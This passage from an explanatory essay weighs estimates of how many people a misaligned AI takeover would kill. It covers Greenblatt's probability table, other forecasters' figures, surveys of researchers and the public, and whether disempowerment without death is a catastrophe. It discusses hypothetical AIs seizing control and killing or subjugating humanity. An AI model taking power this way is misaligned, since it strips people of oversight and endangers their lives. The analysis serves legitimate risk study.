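His arithmetic is therefore sound, but the causes are probably not independent. An AI that doesn't care about people is more likely to kill them at every stage, so the causes would overlap in some futures and the true total would be a little lower.

### The number that matters most

The chance of extinction depends mainly on the 85% figure, the only number that changes in the table. The table assumes that everyone dies if the AI has no motive to spare them.

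| Chance that the AI has a motive to spare people | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 71% |
| 15% | 86% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 94% |

The last two rows use the figures of the sceptical reader who gives the AI at most a 10–15% chance of caring even a little. That reader's estimates for the individual motives add up to a lower total of 7–12%, with 1% for training, 1% for trade with surviving branches of humanity, and 5–10% for aliens. That would put the chance of extinction between 89% and 94%.

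The other inputs make less difference to the chance of extinction. If the chance that the takeover itself kills everyone were 10% instead of 5%, the overall chance of extinction would rise from 22% to 27%. The death toll depends more on how violent the takeover is. If the takeover killed half of all people on average instead of a quarter, expected deaths would rise from 50% to 67% of humanity, even with the same chance of extinction.

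Greenblatt's 85% includes only AIs that would give up a tiny share of their resources to spare people. A commenter on a forum copy of the Redwood Research notes doubts that AIs trained by reinforcement learning would care about people enough to do this. If only half of the AIs that Greenblatt counts would actually make the sacrifice, the chance of extinction rises to 61%.

### How stable the estimates are

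The commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* who didn't count freezing brains as killing was probably Greenblatt. He first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and said it would kill everyone in two thirds of those cases, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later edited the 50% down to perhaps 20%, which would make extinction about 13% likely if the two thirds still applied. The figure in the Redwood notes is 25%.

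So one careful person's estimate may have gone from a third to an eighth and back up to a quarter, though no AI takeover had occurred in that time to provide evidence. Some of the change comes from the definition of extinction, which covers more outcomes in the 2025 notes than in the 2023 comment.

Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence too. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at 35% and mostly accepts Greenblatt's view of what would follow. This implies roughly a 9% chance of extinction, but he and Greenblatt work together, so their views aren't independent. A commenter whose figures were close to Christiano's guessed that the similarity mostly showed how little such numbers mean.

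### Estimates near 90% and above

Another forecaster, replying to Greenblatt, expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly all of them. He gives a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. From this he concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. The figure seems to come from counting half of humanity as dead in the middle group:

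(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89

But this counts only the 37% of futures with many deaths as takeovers, so the 89% estimate is partly circular. A future in which an AI took control without bloodshed would fall in the other 63%. If bloodless takeovers made up ten of those 63 percentage points, the estimate would fall from 89% to 70%.

One of his reasons for expecting all or nothing is that people would fight back as the oceans heated up, and would either stop the AI early or give it a motive to exterminate them. This is a fair objection to any estimate in which industry kills half of humanity unopposed and then stops. He also compares a takeover to an air crash. About half of fatal airline accidents kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak because everyone on a plane hits the ground together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live far apart and depend on modern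 infrastructure to different degrees. A process that destroyed civilisation would need some further way to kill the survivors.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident still, although they avoid giving a percentage. Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he thinks the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies. Greenblatt's method gives a similar result under their view of the AI's motives. If there is a 2% chance that the AI has any motive to spare people, extinction after a takeover is 98% likely.

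### Why surveys don't settle it

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

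A researcher who expects AIs to kill everyone could answer 10%, and so could one who expects them to rule over a comfortable humanity. The survey has other limits. About one in ten of the people invited by AI Impacts replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample includes too few researchers from the leading companies.

Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave extinction or disempowerment more than a 10% chance, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. When AI Impacts asked how good or bad advanced AI would be, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. These results are fairly close, so many respondents may have been thinking mostly of extinction. But a miserable life under AI rule is also extremely bad, so this is only weak evidence.

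*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but respondents interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was much more likely, though not necessarily bad. Another wouldn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

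Some polls separate death from loss of control. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. In it, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely to advance beyond human control. At least a tenth of respondents must therefore have thought loss of control likely without thinking destruction likely. But YouGov didn't ask what would happen to people if AI escaped their control.

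*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of online polls from December 2025, came closer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The median respondent gave a 15% chance of mass loss of life and a 15% chance of disempowerment without it. Taken at face value, these figures again suggest that about half of defeats are deadly. But at most a dozen people answered each question, and the author's figures were 15% and 60%, which would make about one defeat in five deadly.

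Asking only about extinction makes the question clearer but does not reduce disagreement. In a forecasting tournament covering 2023 to 2100, the middle 90% of answers from specialists and proven forecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37%. These figures exclude seven people who answered exactly zero.

### Whether the answer changes what to do

Greenblatt thinks it usually shouldn't matter much to anyone's decisions whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%. Christiano says billions of deaths are unacceptable whether the chance is 10%, 50% or 90%. He also cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover would probably prevent even if nobody died.

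Whether a takeover would kill half of humanity or 90% matters little to someone deciding whether to work on preventing one. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save 40 million lives on average in the first case and 72 million in the second, and either number is a very good reason to do the work.

The answer matters more to someone weighing the risks of AI against its benefits. *Quick polls on AGI doom* treats a chance of "doom" of up to 80% as acceptable, because its author expects most of that to be fairly gentle disempowerment, in which people would lose control but still get help with poverty and ageing. Someone who expected the same takeovers to kill everyone could hardly accept such a risk. Another forum member objected that accepting even a small risk of extinction means accepting a million deaths or more on average, which he called monstrous. The author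 replied by asking about the billions who will die in the coming decades without AI's help.

A government facing an AI that had already seized some power would also need to know how the AI was likely to treat people who surrendered. Fighting on might kill more people than it saved if surrender probably meant a comfortable life under supervision, but the government would have little to lose if surrender meant death.

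### What to tell the public

The commenter who told Soares that most people care more about their families than about the distant universe, apparently Carl Shulman, also made a point about honesty. Frightening people with near-certain death gets them to worry about AI, which Soares wants for the sake of the long-run future. Someone with that goal should check the claim that death is nearly certain as carefully as he would if it were inconvenient, or he may repeat it mainly because it works. If he doesn't believe it, he is deceiving people.

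Soares denies that he is misleading anyone, because every future he finds plausible for humanity involves something he counts as death. He agrees that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on with little technology, confined to the solar system, but he thinks that outcome unlikely. He also argues that remote possibilities, such as aliens restoring the dead, shouldn't stop anyone from giving a plain warning, just as belief in an afterlife doesn't stop people from warning their friends about lethal dangers.

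That is a good defence against the charge of lying, but a less convincing reason for confidence, because in the same exchange Soares says he has given these questions only limited attention. Greenblatt likewise calls his own notes low-effort. A speaker can convey how alarming the risk is without settling the dispute, by saying that AIs might take over, that this could well kill billions of people, and that experts disagree about whether anyone would survive.

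*Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, by Soares and Yudkowsky, from *If Anyone Builds It*, acknowledges that most people simply don't want a rogue AI to kill them, their families or their friends. If that is why most people are listening, they need an accurate answer about whether it would kill people.

### Whether defeat without death is a catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the argument for the danger into six premises. The last is that it would be an existential catastrophe if misaligned AIs permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith gives this premise a 95% probability, assuming the other five are true. His argument would therefore hold even if nobody died.

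The premise is easier to accept for someone who cares most about how people use the whole reachable universe than for someone who mainly wants people to live safe and happy lives, since eight billion people could do that on one planet. About 80% of the 21 people who answered the relevant question in *Quick polls on AGI doom* didn't count disempowerment as doom.

The size of the loss also depends on what people would have done with the universe. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and a future run by misaligned AIs is worth 5 on average. If people would have created a future worth 50, the loss from losing control is 45. If they would have fought wars and installed dictators, leaving a future worth only 10, the loss is 5.

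Some people think an AI-run future could be good in itself, because AIs might have rich and happy lives. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include such AIs, so their success might not count as a catastrophe. Under Ord's definition, which refers to humanity's potential, that depends on whether the AIs count as humanity's heirs. One respondent to the survey of AI safety leaders similarly distinguished losing control from deliberately handing over to a successor species that shares many of our values.

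Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome a future full of other kinds of minds, but they don't expect AIs to bring one about. Nobody would have chosen misaligned AIs as successors. They might feel nothing, or they might be able to suffer and treat one another badly. A good future would then depend mostly on luck, so Carlsmith's premise is probably right about most misaligned AIs. But it isn't true by definition, and his 95% estimate seems a little high given how little anyone knows about what such AIs would value or feel.

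The commenter who was probably Greenblatt goes further than most in finding it plausible that acausal trade would eventually leave the universe looking much the same whether AIs or people won. He still thinks alignment work matters, and he warns that anyone who cares about people alive today should perhaps be very worried about what happens in the meantime. If he is right, a takeover could do little harm to the distant future and still kill billions of people in its first few years.
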